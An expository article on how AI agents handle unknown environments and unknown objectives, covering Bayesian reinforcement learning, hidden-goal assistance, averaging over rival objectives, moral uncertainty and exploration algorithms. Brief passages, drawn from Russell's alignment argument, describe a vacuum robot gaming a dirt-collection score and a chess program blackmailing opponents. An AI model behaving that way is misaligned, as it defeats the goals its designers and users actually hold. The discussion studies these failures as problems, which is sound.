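# Unknown environments and unknown objectives: how an agent learns what it is being asked to achieve

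## What it means for an environment or an objective to be unknown

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a delivery robot, a company or a person. Accounts of how an agent should behave usually assume that it knows how the world responds to its actions and what standard somebody will use to judge the result. Many agents lack one or the other. A robot in a strange kitchen faces an unknown environment because it doesn't know which cupboard doors stick, and a digital assistant with a new owner faces an unknown objective because it doesn't know what that owner likes.

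A household robot's owner says "clean up the desk" and leaves the room. On the desk are a mug, some cables and a pile of loose papers. Most of the terms for describing the robot's situation come from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The *performance measure* is the outside standard for judging the agent's behavior, which here is roughly how happy the owner is with the desk that evening. The *task environment* consists of that measure, the surrounding world (desk, room, owner), and the agent's means of acting and sensing (an arm, a camera).

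Three more terms describe the agent's calculations. A *transition model*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state of the world, for each current state and action. If the robot lifts the mug by its rim, the model might assign a probability of 0.95 to the mug landing in the sink and 0.05 to it landing on the floor. A *reward function*, R(s, a), represents the performance measure by giving states and actions a numerical score, say one point for each item off the desk and minus fifty for a broken mug. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Given the transition model and the reward function, the agent needs no further facts to compute the best policy, though the computation may be too large to carry out.

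The reward function stands in for the performance measure, and the two can differ. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on the textbook's second chapter, describes an agent's internal score as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure" and adds that maximizing it is rational by the outside standard only if the two agree. If they differ, the robot can get the maximum reward and still remove papers its owner wanted to keep.

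Here, an agent "knows" something if the information is in its program or data in a form that affects its choices. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected performance, given what it has observed so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in. In their example, a pedestrian crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. The crossing was rational even though it ended badly. Stepping into a busy road without looking would be irrational, because the pedestrian could have looked first and had good reason to. What an agent doesn't know affects which action is rational, and often the rational action is to gather more information.

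### Rules, hidden cards and dice

Russell and Norvig call an environment *known* if the agent knows the outcomes of all its actions, or their probabilities where chance plays a part. Otherwise the environment is *unknown*, and the agent has to learn how it works. They point out that the distinction strictly describes what the agent (or its designer) knows, rather than the environment itself. The same game of chess is a known environment for a program that is given the rules and an unknown one for a program that has to work them out from play.

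Whether an environment is known is easily confused with two other distinctions, one of which is whether it is observable. An environment is *fully observable* if the agent's sensors show everything about the current state that matters to its choice, and *partially observable* if they don't. Solitaire is known but only partially observable, because the player knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards. In a new video game, the screen may show the entire state even though the player doesn't know what the buttons do before trying them.

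An environment is *deterministic* if the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. For other environments, Russell and Norvig distinguish a *nondeterministic* model, which lists the possible outcomes ("there's a chance of rain tomorrow"), from a *stochastic* one, which assigns them probabilities ("there's a 25% chance"). A deterministic environment can still be unknown to the agent, just as a visitor to a strange house may not know which lamp a light switch controls.

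| Situation | Does the agent know the rules? | Does it see the whole state? | Does chance affect what happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | yes | no |
| Solitaire | yes | no | no, after the shuffle |
| Backgammon | yes | yes | yes, through the dice |
| A new video game | no | yes | depends on the game |
| A rented car in an unfamiliar country | partly | no | yes |

In practice, these categories overlap. A deterministic world can look random to an agent that sees only part of it, and Russell and Norvig acknowledge that most real situations have so many unobserved details that an agent has to treat them as nondeterministic. A taxi driver, for example, can't track the state of every tire on the road. The distinctions still matter, because an agent that treats its own ignorance as chance will miscalculate.

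### Not knowing is not the same as chance

Suppose the robot plans to put the papers in a desk drawer now and the cables in the same drawer later, so the drawer must open twice. The robot assigns a 50% probability to the drawer opening on any single pull.

That could be true in two ways. The catch may be worn and release half the time, with each pull independent of the last. Then the plan succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Or the catch may be fine, and the drawer is either locked or unlocked, at even odds. An unlocked drawer opens both times and a locked one never does, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.5. The robot's forecast for the next pull is the same in both cases, but the plan is twice as likely to work in the second.

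A possible lock isn't always better than a worn catch. If the robot has two tries and needs the drawer to open only once, the worn catch gives it a 0.75 chance of success, because it fails only if both pulls fail, while the drawer that may be locked still gives 0.5. The possible lock means both pulls have the same outcome, which helps a plan that needs repeated success and hurts one that relies on second chances. It also makes a test pull useful, because one pull shows whether the drawer is locked, whereas a pull on the worn catch doesn't change the odds for the next one.

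*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with a coin. One agent believes that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any particular toss, so no test of single-toss forecasts can tell the agents apart, even if one is badly wrong about the coin. A test of forecasts for several tosses together can, because the first agent gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, while the second gives it 1/3.

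Not knowing also differs from chance in what an agent can do about it. For example, an agent might face two slot machines. The agent knows that the known machine pays 1 with probability 0.5. The mystery machine pays 1 with a fixed probability p that the agent doesn't know, and the agent considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a single pull, the agent expects the same payoff from either machine, because the average of p is also 0.5.

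Now give the agent two pulls. If it plays the known machine twice, it expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If it starts with the mystery machine, the calculation goes like this:

- The first pull is worth 0.5 on average.
- With probability 0.5 it pays. Machines with a high p pay more often, so a win shifts the agent's belief toward high values, and the expected value of p rises to 2/3. The agent stays, and the second pull is worth 2/3.
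- With probability 0.5 it doesn't pay. The expected value of p falls to 1/3, so the agent switches to the known machine, and the second pull is worth 0.5.

The total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.083. The extra 0.083 comes entirely from being able to switch, since an agent that committed in advance to pulling the mystery machine twice would expect 1.0 again.

The drawer and slot machine examples both depend on the variance of the success rate p, which measures how widely the agent's belief about p is spread. The probability of two successes in a row is the average of p², which equals the square of the average of p plus the variance. If the agent knows that p is 0.5, the variance is zero and the probability is 0.25. If its belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the probability is 1/3. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the variance is 1/4 and the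 probability is 0.5. In each case, the gain from trying the mystery machine first equals the variance (1/12 is the 0.083 above). If the agent replaces the whole spread with its average, 0.5, before calculating, it misses both the higher probability of two successes and the gain from trying the machine.

Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge *epistemic*. On the usual account, more evidence removes epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of someone who has a new coin and is unsure whether it is biased. More tosses will help them find out, but even if they knew for certain that the coin was fair, they couldn't predict the next toss.

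That gloss works well for coins and drawers but less well in general. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that whether some uncertainty counts as irreducible can depend on which models the agent considers. The robot might treat the worn catch as sticking at random, when a better model would show that it sticks only on pulls from the left. More evidence doesn't always reduce plain ignorance, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates ignorance that more data of the same sort can reduce from ignorance that only data from another source can reduce. If the drawer has an electronic lock and the office has never lost power, the robot can watch the drawer for a year without learning what the lock does in a blackout, but it would learn this from a single blackout.

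### When the objective is the missing piece

The robot could know every fact about drawers, mugs and cables and still not know what to do with the papers. Russell and Norvig give two reasons why an agent may not know its performance measure.

The designer may not be sure how to write down the objective. If the designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it sucks up in an eight-hour shift, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it up again. A better score would give a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a penalty for electricity use and noise. But a machine that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same score as one that cleans furiously and then takes long breaks, and it isn't obvious which the household would prefer. The problem is worse for self-driving cars. A car with a strict goal of safety would stay in the garage,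 because any road carries some risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a minute's progress.

The designer may also not know who the user will be. A company ships one assistant to thousands of people with different tastes. A taxi driver usually can't tell in advance whether a new passenger wants a leisurely or a quick ride.

Incomplete instructions are a more ordinary cause, and they don't require any failure by the designer. The desk's owner may know exactly what they want, but "Clean up the desk" doesn't specify it. The papers might be scrap or tax records, and the owner might be delighted to find the cables in the drawer or might spend an hour looking for them. The owner has the missing information, and the agent might get it by asking a single question.

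Sometimes nobody states the goal, and the agent has to discover it by acting. If the new video game in the earlier example had no manual and no score on the screen, the player would wander around until something ended the level, and would learn from that what the goal was.

The game signals success, but a desk gives the robot no such signal. If the robot throws the papers away, its camera shows a clear desk but not whether the owner wanted that. *Intelligent Agents* makes the general point that an agent's observations alone don't indicate how well it is doing, so the standard has to come from something else. This makes the two kinds of ignorance different. The robot can learn about the drawer by pulling on it, but it can't learn whether the owner wants the papers by pushing them around. That evidence has to come from a person, through what they say or do or the traces they have left behind.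 Russell and Norvig conclude that an unknown performance measure brings a second agent into the problem, even when the robot appears to be working alone.

### The older assumption and Russell's case against it

For most of the field's history, AI researchers assumed that people would supply a complete objective and the machine would pursue it. Russell and Norvig call this the *standard model* and note that other fields use it too. Control theorists minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss function, and in economics, decision makers maximize utility. Earlier editions of their textbook also adopted the standard model. The fourth edition no longer assumes that the system knows its objective, and its preface lists this among the main changes.

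Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, recalls that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but long continued to assume that it knew the objective perfectly. That assumption is reasonable for puzzles and games but odd for tasks like recommending medical treatments, where the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and no system starts out knowing them.

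If an agent is unsure which of several objectives is the true one, it can weight each by its probability and maximize the sum, which leaves an ordinary problem with one definite objective. Russell grants that this works when the agent can never learn more, but it fails whenever further evidence might arrive. In the slot machine example, the average was all that mattered with a single pull, but with two pulls, an agent that kept only the average lost its reason to try the mystery machine. Similarly, a robot that averages "keep the papers" and "bin the papers" into one score loses its reason to ask which it should do.

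In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the usual definition of machine intelligence is dangerous. It rates a machine by how well its behavior is likely to serve its goals. Machines have no goals of their own, so people must supply them. People are bad at this, as stories about three wishes suggest. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, after watching a checkers program outplay its creator, that anyone who can't effectively interfere with a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Russell adds that a more capable machine makes the problem worse because it pursues the wrong purpose more successfully.

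One reply is that designers can fix a bad objective when they notice it. Russell and Norvig agree that this works in a laboratory, where one can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. It doesn't work once the system is out in the world and the damage is real. Nor is a simple objective necessarily a safe one. Winning at chess seems harmless until the program can reason about things beyond the board, at which point blackmailing the opponent, or bribing the audience to make distracting noises, becomes a way to win. (Human players got there first. Ruy López advised his readers in 1561 to set up the board with the sun in the other player's eyes.)

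Russell's present-day example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their designers typically set them to maximize the probability that a user clicks. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they like, or by making their tastes more predictable so that they are easier to serve. Russell thinks that people with more extreme political views click more predictably. He also holds these algorithms partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism, but his argument is very short for such a large causal claim. His case needs only the weaker point that what gets clicks can differ from what is good for the user, and that rewarding an algorithm for clicks gives it no incentive to favor the user's good when the two differ.

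Russell proposes changing the definition so that machines should be *beneficial*, meaning that their actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives. Because those objectives are in people, the machines will be uncertain about them. Russell calls this uncertainty "a feature, not a bug". A machine that doesn't know the full objective has a reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. The old model still applies as a special case, for tasks where someone can write down the whole objective.

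Russell's account of the problem looks stronger than his solution. The vacuum cleaner and self-driving car examples make it hard to believe that people can reliably write down what they want. But Russell also claims that uncertain machines will *necessarily* defer to people, and uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that. A robot that is 99.9% sure the papers are scrap is still uncertain, but it may well throw them away without asking. Its behavior depends on which objectives it considers possible and how much probability it gives each, and somebody has to choose those too.

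## Stating what the agent does not know as probabilities

The usual mathematical model of a decision-maker is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), and it has no place for ignorance. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition model P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for only γᵗ of its face value. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average, and the best value the agent can get from a state, V*(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

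V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

An agent that lacks P or R can't fill in this equation. The standard remedy is to treat whatever the agent doesn't know as a hidden part of the state, like a face-down card in solitaire. That makes the problem a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the latest observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The agent always knows its own belief, so counting the belief as part of the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again, though a much larger one.

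### Unknown transition probabilities

Control engineers first used this approach for unknown dynamics. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it to work on "dual control" in 1961. The version for finite sets of states and actions is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, in which the agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state.

If the robot starts with a tally of one "opened" and one "stuck" before it has touched the desk drawer, it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its estimate therefore starts at 1/2 and changes with each pull in the same way as the estimate for the mystery slot machine.

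The enlarged state, or *hyper-state*, is the physical state together with all the tallies, φ. The Bellman equation becomes:

V*(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ (φ(s, a, s′) / Σₛ″ φ(s, a, s″)) V*(s′, φ′) ]

The fraction is the agent's current estimate of the transition probability, and φ′ is φ with the count for the latest transition increased by one. An informative action leads to hyper-states in which the agent can choose better, so the equation already includes the value of information and the designer doesn't have to add an exploration bonus. An agent following the resulting policy still collects less reward on average than one that knew the dynamics from the start, because it may spend some steps learning them.

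*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the tallies as "a memory of past experiences". The starting tallies represent experiences the agent never had, and their size matters as well as their ratio. A robot that starts with tallies of one and one lowers its estimate from 1/2 to 1/3 after a single stuck pull. A robot that starts with fifty and fifty also has an initial estimate of 1/2, but one stuck pull lowers it only to about 0.495, and it would take 50 stuck pulls in a row to reach 1/3.

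*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) builds the same process using the agent's whole history instead of the tallies, which also allows priors that a table of counts can't express. Either way, the number of hyper-states the agent could reach in t steps grows roughly as |S|ᵗ, so ten physical states and six steps give about a million. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the exact equation computationally intractable, and in practice people approximate it.

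### An unknown objective

The same method works when the agent does not know the objective. The reward function takes one more argument, R(s, a; θ), where the objective parameter θ specifies which candidate objective is the true one. For the papers on the desk, θ might have two possible values, *bin* and *keep*. The parameter belongs to the hidden part of the state and stays the same throughout the task.

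*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the problem of a software assistant helping a person whose goal it doesn't know as a *hidden-goal MDP*. The person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, then takes turns acting with the assistant. The assistant sees the whole state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. It is as if there were one ordinary MDP for each goal, all with the same states, and the assistant were placed in one at random without being told which. The assistant has to infer the goal from the person's behavior; for example, someone who gets out flour and yeast is probably not making a salad.

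Even when the only hidden fact never changes, the assistant's problem is as hard in the worst case as a general POMDP. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if every action has a predictable result, because the person may act randomly. However, the proof relies on a person whose actions give the assistant no useful information about the goal until the episode is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", and the problem is probably easier with desk owners.

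An agent that is uncertain about its objective still has a fixed aim that determines what it does, which is to maximize R(s, a; θ) for the true θ. The only thing it doesn't know is the value of θ. Similarly, a taxi driver can intend to take the next passenger wherever they want to go without yet knowing where that is. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, somebody writes down a set of values, seals it in an envelope, and gives a machine the final goal of realizing whatever values the envelope contains. The machine's goal doesn't change as it learns more about the contents.

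Keeping the aim separate from θ also avoids the mistake of making the agent adopt people's desires as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot should want them to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

Daniel Dewey proposed a general agent of this kind in 2011. Dewey objected that ordinary reinforcement learners aim to maximize their own expected rewards, which isn't a goal people share. A *value learner* starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores complete histories of what the agent did and observed. To choose an action, it considers the histories that might follow and scores each one under every utility function in the pool. It then weights those scores by how probable each utility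 function would be, given that history. The agent therefore considers what it expects to learn about its objective as well as what it believes now.

The designer still has to specify a likelihood, the probability of each observation given each value of θ, or give the agent a way to learn it, because observations bear on θ only through the likelihood. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which uses the same hidden θ, notes that what a robot learns from a person's action depends on that person's entire policy. If the owner normally throws scrap away at once but has left the papers on the desk for a week, that is good evidence for *keep*. It is hardly evidence at all if the owner never throws anything away. So instead of writing down what people want, the designer has to write down how people who want different things behave, which may be no easier.

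### When the average is enough

Suppose the robot can either bin the papers or stack them neatly in a corner of the desk. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting the papers gone and 0.4 to the owner wanting them kept. Binning them is worth +10 in the first case and −10 in the second, while stacking them is worth +1 either way.

| Action | Owner wants papers binned (0.6) | Owner wants papers kept (0.4) | Average |
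|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Stack | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If the robot can learn nothing more, it bins the papers. Four times in ten that will be a mistake, but on these numbers it is the better bet. (If the owner is within earshot, the robot has a third option.)

The robot behaves exactly like one that is certain binning is worth 2. This holds far beyond the desk, and the proof is short. Write b(θ) for the agent's belief. The agent wants the policy π with the highest average value over all the candidate objectives:

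Σ_θ b(θ) · E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

E_π is the average over the histories that π might produce. Now assume that θ affects neither the dynamics nor anything the agent will observe. Then π produces the same histories with the same probabilities whatever θ is, so the agent can average the rewards first and get the same total:

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ],  where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ)

That is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with the average reward function R̄. Since the two totals are equal for every policy, the same policy is best in both problems.

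Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for a learner that has watched an expert, has formed a belief about the expert's reward function and must now act alone. In their notation, the state values under a policy are (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T is that policy's transition matrix and R the list of rewards. T doesn't depend on the rewards, so value is linear in reward, and a policy's average value under the learner's belief equals its value under the average reward.

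Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to a robot that makes office supplies. The person's reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, and the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average θ is 1/2, so making 50 of each (worth 50) is better than making 90 of either (worth 45). Suppose the person then makes two staples and no paperclips, and the robot concludes that θ is below 1/3. The average falls to 1/6, and 90 staples are now worth 75, while 50 of each are still worth 50. The robot therefore makes 90 staples, just as it would if it knew that θ was exactly 1/6.

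As Russell grants, uncertainty about the objective changes what an agent does only if the agent can still receive evidence about the objective. If it can't, an agent that is unsure of the objective behaves the same as one that is sure the objective is R̄.

In most real settings, though, the assumption is false. An owner who wanted the papers may wince when the robot picks them up, and then θ affects what the robot observes. Or the owner may take them back out of the bin, and then θ affects what happens next. In a hidden-goal MDP, the person's actions depend on the goal, and the assistant sees them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers a simple version in which the person says nothing for a while and then reveals the whole reward function at once. Until then, the best agent trades off its average reward against its ability to serve many different reward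 functions later. This favors stacking the papers on the desk, since the robot can still throw them away later.

The result also requires an agent that maximizes expected reward. A robot that guarded against the worst case would compare −10 with +1 and stack the papers, whatever the probabilities were.

### Why averaging fails for dynamics

An agent can average its candidate transition models in the same way for a single step, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the next state. Over several steps the probabilities multiply, so averaging them first gives the wrong answer, as it did for the drawer that might be locked.

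A second problem is that the state an agent has reached is itself evidence about which model is right, as Su and Petrik (2024) explain in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*. Suppose the robot at first considers a shelf above the desk equally likely to be sturdy or weak. A sturdy shelf holds each box the robot puts on it with probability 0.9, and a weak shelf holds each box with probability 0.1. The robot has put one box up, and the box has stayed there. A second box is worth +1 if it holds and −2 if it falls.

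With the averaged model, the shelf holds the second box with probability 0.5, so trying is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the robot stops. But a weak shelf would probably have dropped the first box. Since the first box stayed up, the shelf is sturdy with probability 0.9 and holds the second box with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Trying is then worth 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46, so the robot should go ahead.

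Su and Petrik criticize an earlier algorithm that keeps the candidate models separate, which is better than averaging them, but weights them by their prior probabilities in every state. Their own algorithm weights each model by the joint probability that the model is true and that the agent is in a given state at a given time. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as the earlier one. It can still miss the best policy, because finding the best policy that depends only on the current state and time is NP-hard when there are several candidate models.

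Steimle et al. (2021) report in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that the averaged model may be close to optimal when the candidate models are similar, and that the loss tends to grow as they differ more. For example, a robot that is unsure whether a drawer sticks 10% or 12% of the time can safely use 11%.

### Where the prior comes from

The robot needs some basis for its probability of 0.6, because its decision is sensitive to that number. If p is the probability that the owner wants the papers binned, binning them is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, which is more than stacking is worth only if p is above 0.55. If a designer saw no reason to favor either objective and set p to 0.5, the robot would stack the papers.

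Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors over reward functions. If the designer knows nothing about the rewards, every value between a minimum and a maximum can be equally likely, independently for each state. If most states probably matter little, a bell curve or a more sharply peaked distribution, centered on zero, makes more sense. For tasks with a definite goal, they suggest a distribution with peaks at both ends, since a few states should be very good and the rest poor.

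These priors are reasonable starting points for a learner that is about to watch an expert, but on their own they give an agent no guidance. Each treats all states alike, so the average reward is the same in every state and every policy has the same expected value. By the average-reward result, a robot with such a prior and no evidence would be indifferent between stacking the papers, binning them and burning them. The knowledge that hardly anyone wants their papers burned has to come from the designer or from data. Ramachandran and Amir build some such knowledge into a prior for adventure games, where situations that differ in only one detail tend to have similar rewards.

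Data can help set the prior. If a company finds that 600 of its last 1,000 customers wanted loose papers thrown away, 0.6 is a reasonable starting probability for customer 1,001. It is less reasonable if that customer is an accountant, who may need to keep the papers. Fern and colleagues have the assistant estimate the distribution of goals and the person's habits from the person it is helping. These estimates improve as the assistant spends more time with that person, so the prior matters most at the start. If the designer leaves out an objective altogether, its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it.

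### Putting rival objectives on one scale

Somebody had to choose the prior, and also had to decide that a point under *bin* is worth the same as a point under *keep*. If we multiply both *keep* payoffs by ten, binning is worth −100 and stacking +10 under *keep*. Binning then averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 and stacking averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, so the robot stacks the papers.

Yet the new *keep* column describes the same preferences as the old one. Under both, an owner who wants the papers kept prefers stacking to binning and would make the same choices in any gamble between outcomes. If owners always chose the best option, watching them would never show which column was right. Adding the same constant to both *keep* payoffs does not change the decision. Adding 100, for example, raises both averages by 40. The decision does depend on the relative size of the units in the columns,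 which can matter more than the probabilities.

Philosophers have the same problem with moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a meal out or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know what to do. The book calls the strength of the reasons to choose an option its *choiceworthiness*. Under many theories, choiceworthiness can be measured only on an *interval scale*, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. One can multiply every score by a positive number k and add any number c without changing the theory, and this is the same kind of rescaling that changed the robot's decision.

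The simplest proposal is to follow the most probable objective. This rule doesn't require comparing units between objectives, and the robot bins the papers in both versions of the table. But the rule ignores stakes, so the robot would bin the papers even if a mistake meant the owner lost a house. The result also depends on how the objectives are divided. If *bin* is split into "the owner wants them shredded" (0.3) and "the owner wants them recycled" (0.3), *keep* becomes the most probable objective at 0.4, although the robot has learned nothing new.

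MacAskill and colleagues propose maximizing expected choiceworthiness by default, which is what the robot did at first. This accounts for the stakes under each objective, but it can give high stakes too much weight. If a third candidate has a probability of 0.001 and values binning the papers at −10,000, it lowers the average for binning by 10 points, to about −8. An objective that the robot considers almost certainly false then determines its choice. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. The proposal also needs a common unit, and some theories may not have one.

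For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues borrow from the study of voting. One such method, the Borda count, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, weighted here by the probability of each theory. With two options, binning wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose the robot can also stack the papers on the floor, which is worse than stacking them on the desk under both objectives but better than binning them under *keep*. Binning gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and stacking on the desk gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so adding an option the robot would never choose changes its decision.

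One proposal for theories that measure how much better one option is than another, but share no unit, is *variance voting*. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread across the options, then takes the weighted average. The rescaling cancels the effect of multiplying the *keep* payoffs by ten, so the robot bins the papers either way. But the factor of ten may reflect a real difference in what is at stake. If one possible owner mildly prefers a clear desk and the other would lose the only copy of a will, the two objectives should not have equal influence, as they do under variance voting.

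The robot has one advantage over Alice. Both of its candidate objectives belong to the same person, so the designer can measure them in something that person already trades off, such as time. If a clear desk saves the owner ten minutes and replacing a lost tax record takes ten hours, the payoffs should differ by a factor of sixty, and no convention for scaling the objectives should remove that difference. Time is only a rough unit, since an hour on the phone to the tax office may be worse than an hour of tidying. It works less well for a robot with several owners, because one person's hour may matter more than another's.

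## Learning how an unknown environment works

Suppose the desk's owner has now completely settled the objective. The robot must put the cables in either of two drawers every evening, and it gets one point if the drawer it picks opens on the first pull. The only thing the robot doesn't know is how likely each drawer is to do so. The top drawer has opened on the first pull on 60 evenings out of 100. The robot has tried the bottom drawer once, and it stuck.

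A robot that goes by these estimates alone (60% against 0%) will never try the bottom drawer again. If that drawer really opens nine times in ten, the robot will lose 0.3 points an evening because of one unlucky pull. But if the drawer really is bad, pulling it more will also lose points. Researchers call this the trade-off between *exploitation*, doing what looks best on the evidence so far, and *exploration*, trying something to learn about it. The mystery slot machine posed the same problem. Because the exact Bayes-adaptive solution is intractable, people use simpler rules and prove limits on how much those rules can lose.

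### Optimism

One such rule is to treat anything the agent has hardly tried as if it were good. For years this was a handy trick without much theory behind it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave it a formal justification. Their algorithm also handles games against an opponent, but for a single agent it works like this:

1. The agent starts with an invented model of the world. In this model, every action in every state pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest reward forever. The agent marks every pair of state and action "unknown".
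2. It computes the best policy for the invented model over the next T steps and follows it.
3. It records what each action pays and where it leads.
4. Once it has tried a pair often enough, it marks the pair "known" and replaces the invented entry with the frequencies it has observed. Then it goes back to step 2.

The agent always takes the action that is best in its model. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the model overestimates the reward from unknown state-action pairs. The proof rests on the fact that in any stretch of T steps, either the agent is likely to reach an unknown pair and learn from it, or it will probably stay among known pairs, where the model is accurate. In the second case, no other policy can be much better, because the model overestimates the value of everything else. The number of pairs is limited, so the agent soon earns close to the best possible reward.

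"Soon" here means within a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem, which can still be enormous. With ten states, ten-step plans, rewards of at most 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, the proof requires about 64 billion tries of each action in each state. This is a worst-case figure, and anyone using R-max on a real task would choose a far smaller one.

UCRL2, an algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), replaces the switch from unknown to known with error margins that shrink as the agent gathers evidence. The agent considers every world whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within these margins of its estimates. It picks the world where it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for that world. It recalculates whenever it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action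 in some state.

A simple margin for a drawer pulled N times is 1/√N. The top drawer's highest plausible rate is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The bottom drawer's is 0 + 1 = 1, so the robot pulls the bottom drawer. If it sticks twice more, its highest plausible rate falls to 0.58 and the robot goes back to the top one. UCRL2's actual margins also widen slowly with the total time elapsed, so the robot eventually retries a drawer it has neglected.

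### How much a learner loses

The usual measure of a learner's performance is its *regret*, the reward it misses because it didn't know the world from the start. If the best policy earns ρ* per step on average, then

regret after T steps = T·ρ* − (reward the learner actually collected).

Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

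S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D, the *diameter* of the world, is the average number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this average is largest. The theorem assumes that S and A are finite and known to the agent, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the rules don't change, and that D is finite.

Because T is under the square root, a learner that runs 100 times as long has a bound only slightly more than ten times as large, and its average loss per step goes to zero as T grows. But the constants are large. For ten states, four actions, a diameter of ten and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds T until about 1.1 billion steps have passed. Until then it is uninformative, because a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 1 per step.

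Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since for any learner there is some world in which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) closed most of the gap in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, using tighter margins to reduce the upper bound to the order of √(DΓSAT), ignoring logarithms. Here Γ is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to. It is small in most worlds, because an action such as pulling a drawer can lead to only a few states.

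### Posterior sampling

An optimistic agent has to search all plausible worlds for the best one. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) studies a method in which the agent plans for only one world at a time. The agent starts with a prior over possible worlds. At the beginning of each episode (a run of fixed length, after which the world resets), it draws one world at random from its current belief. It works out the best policy for that world, follows it until the episode ends, and uses what happened to update its belief. The idea goes back to a 1933 method for choosing between uncertain options, now called *Thompson sampling*.

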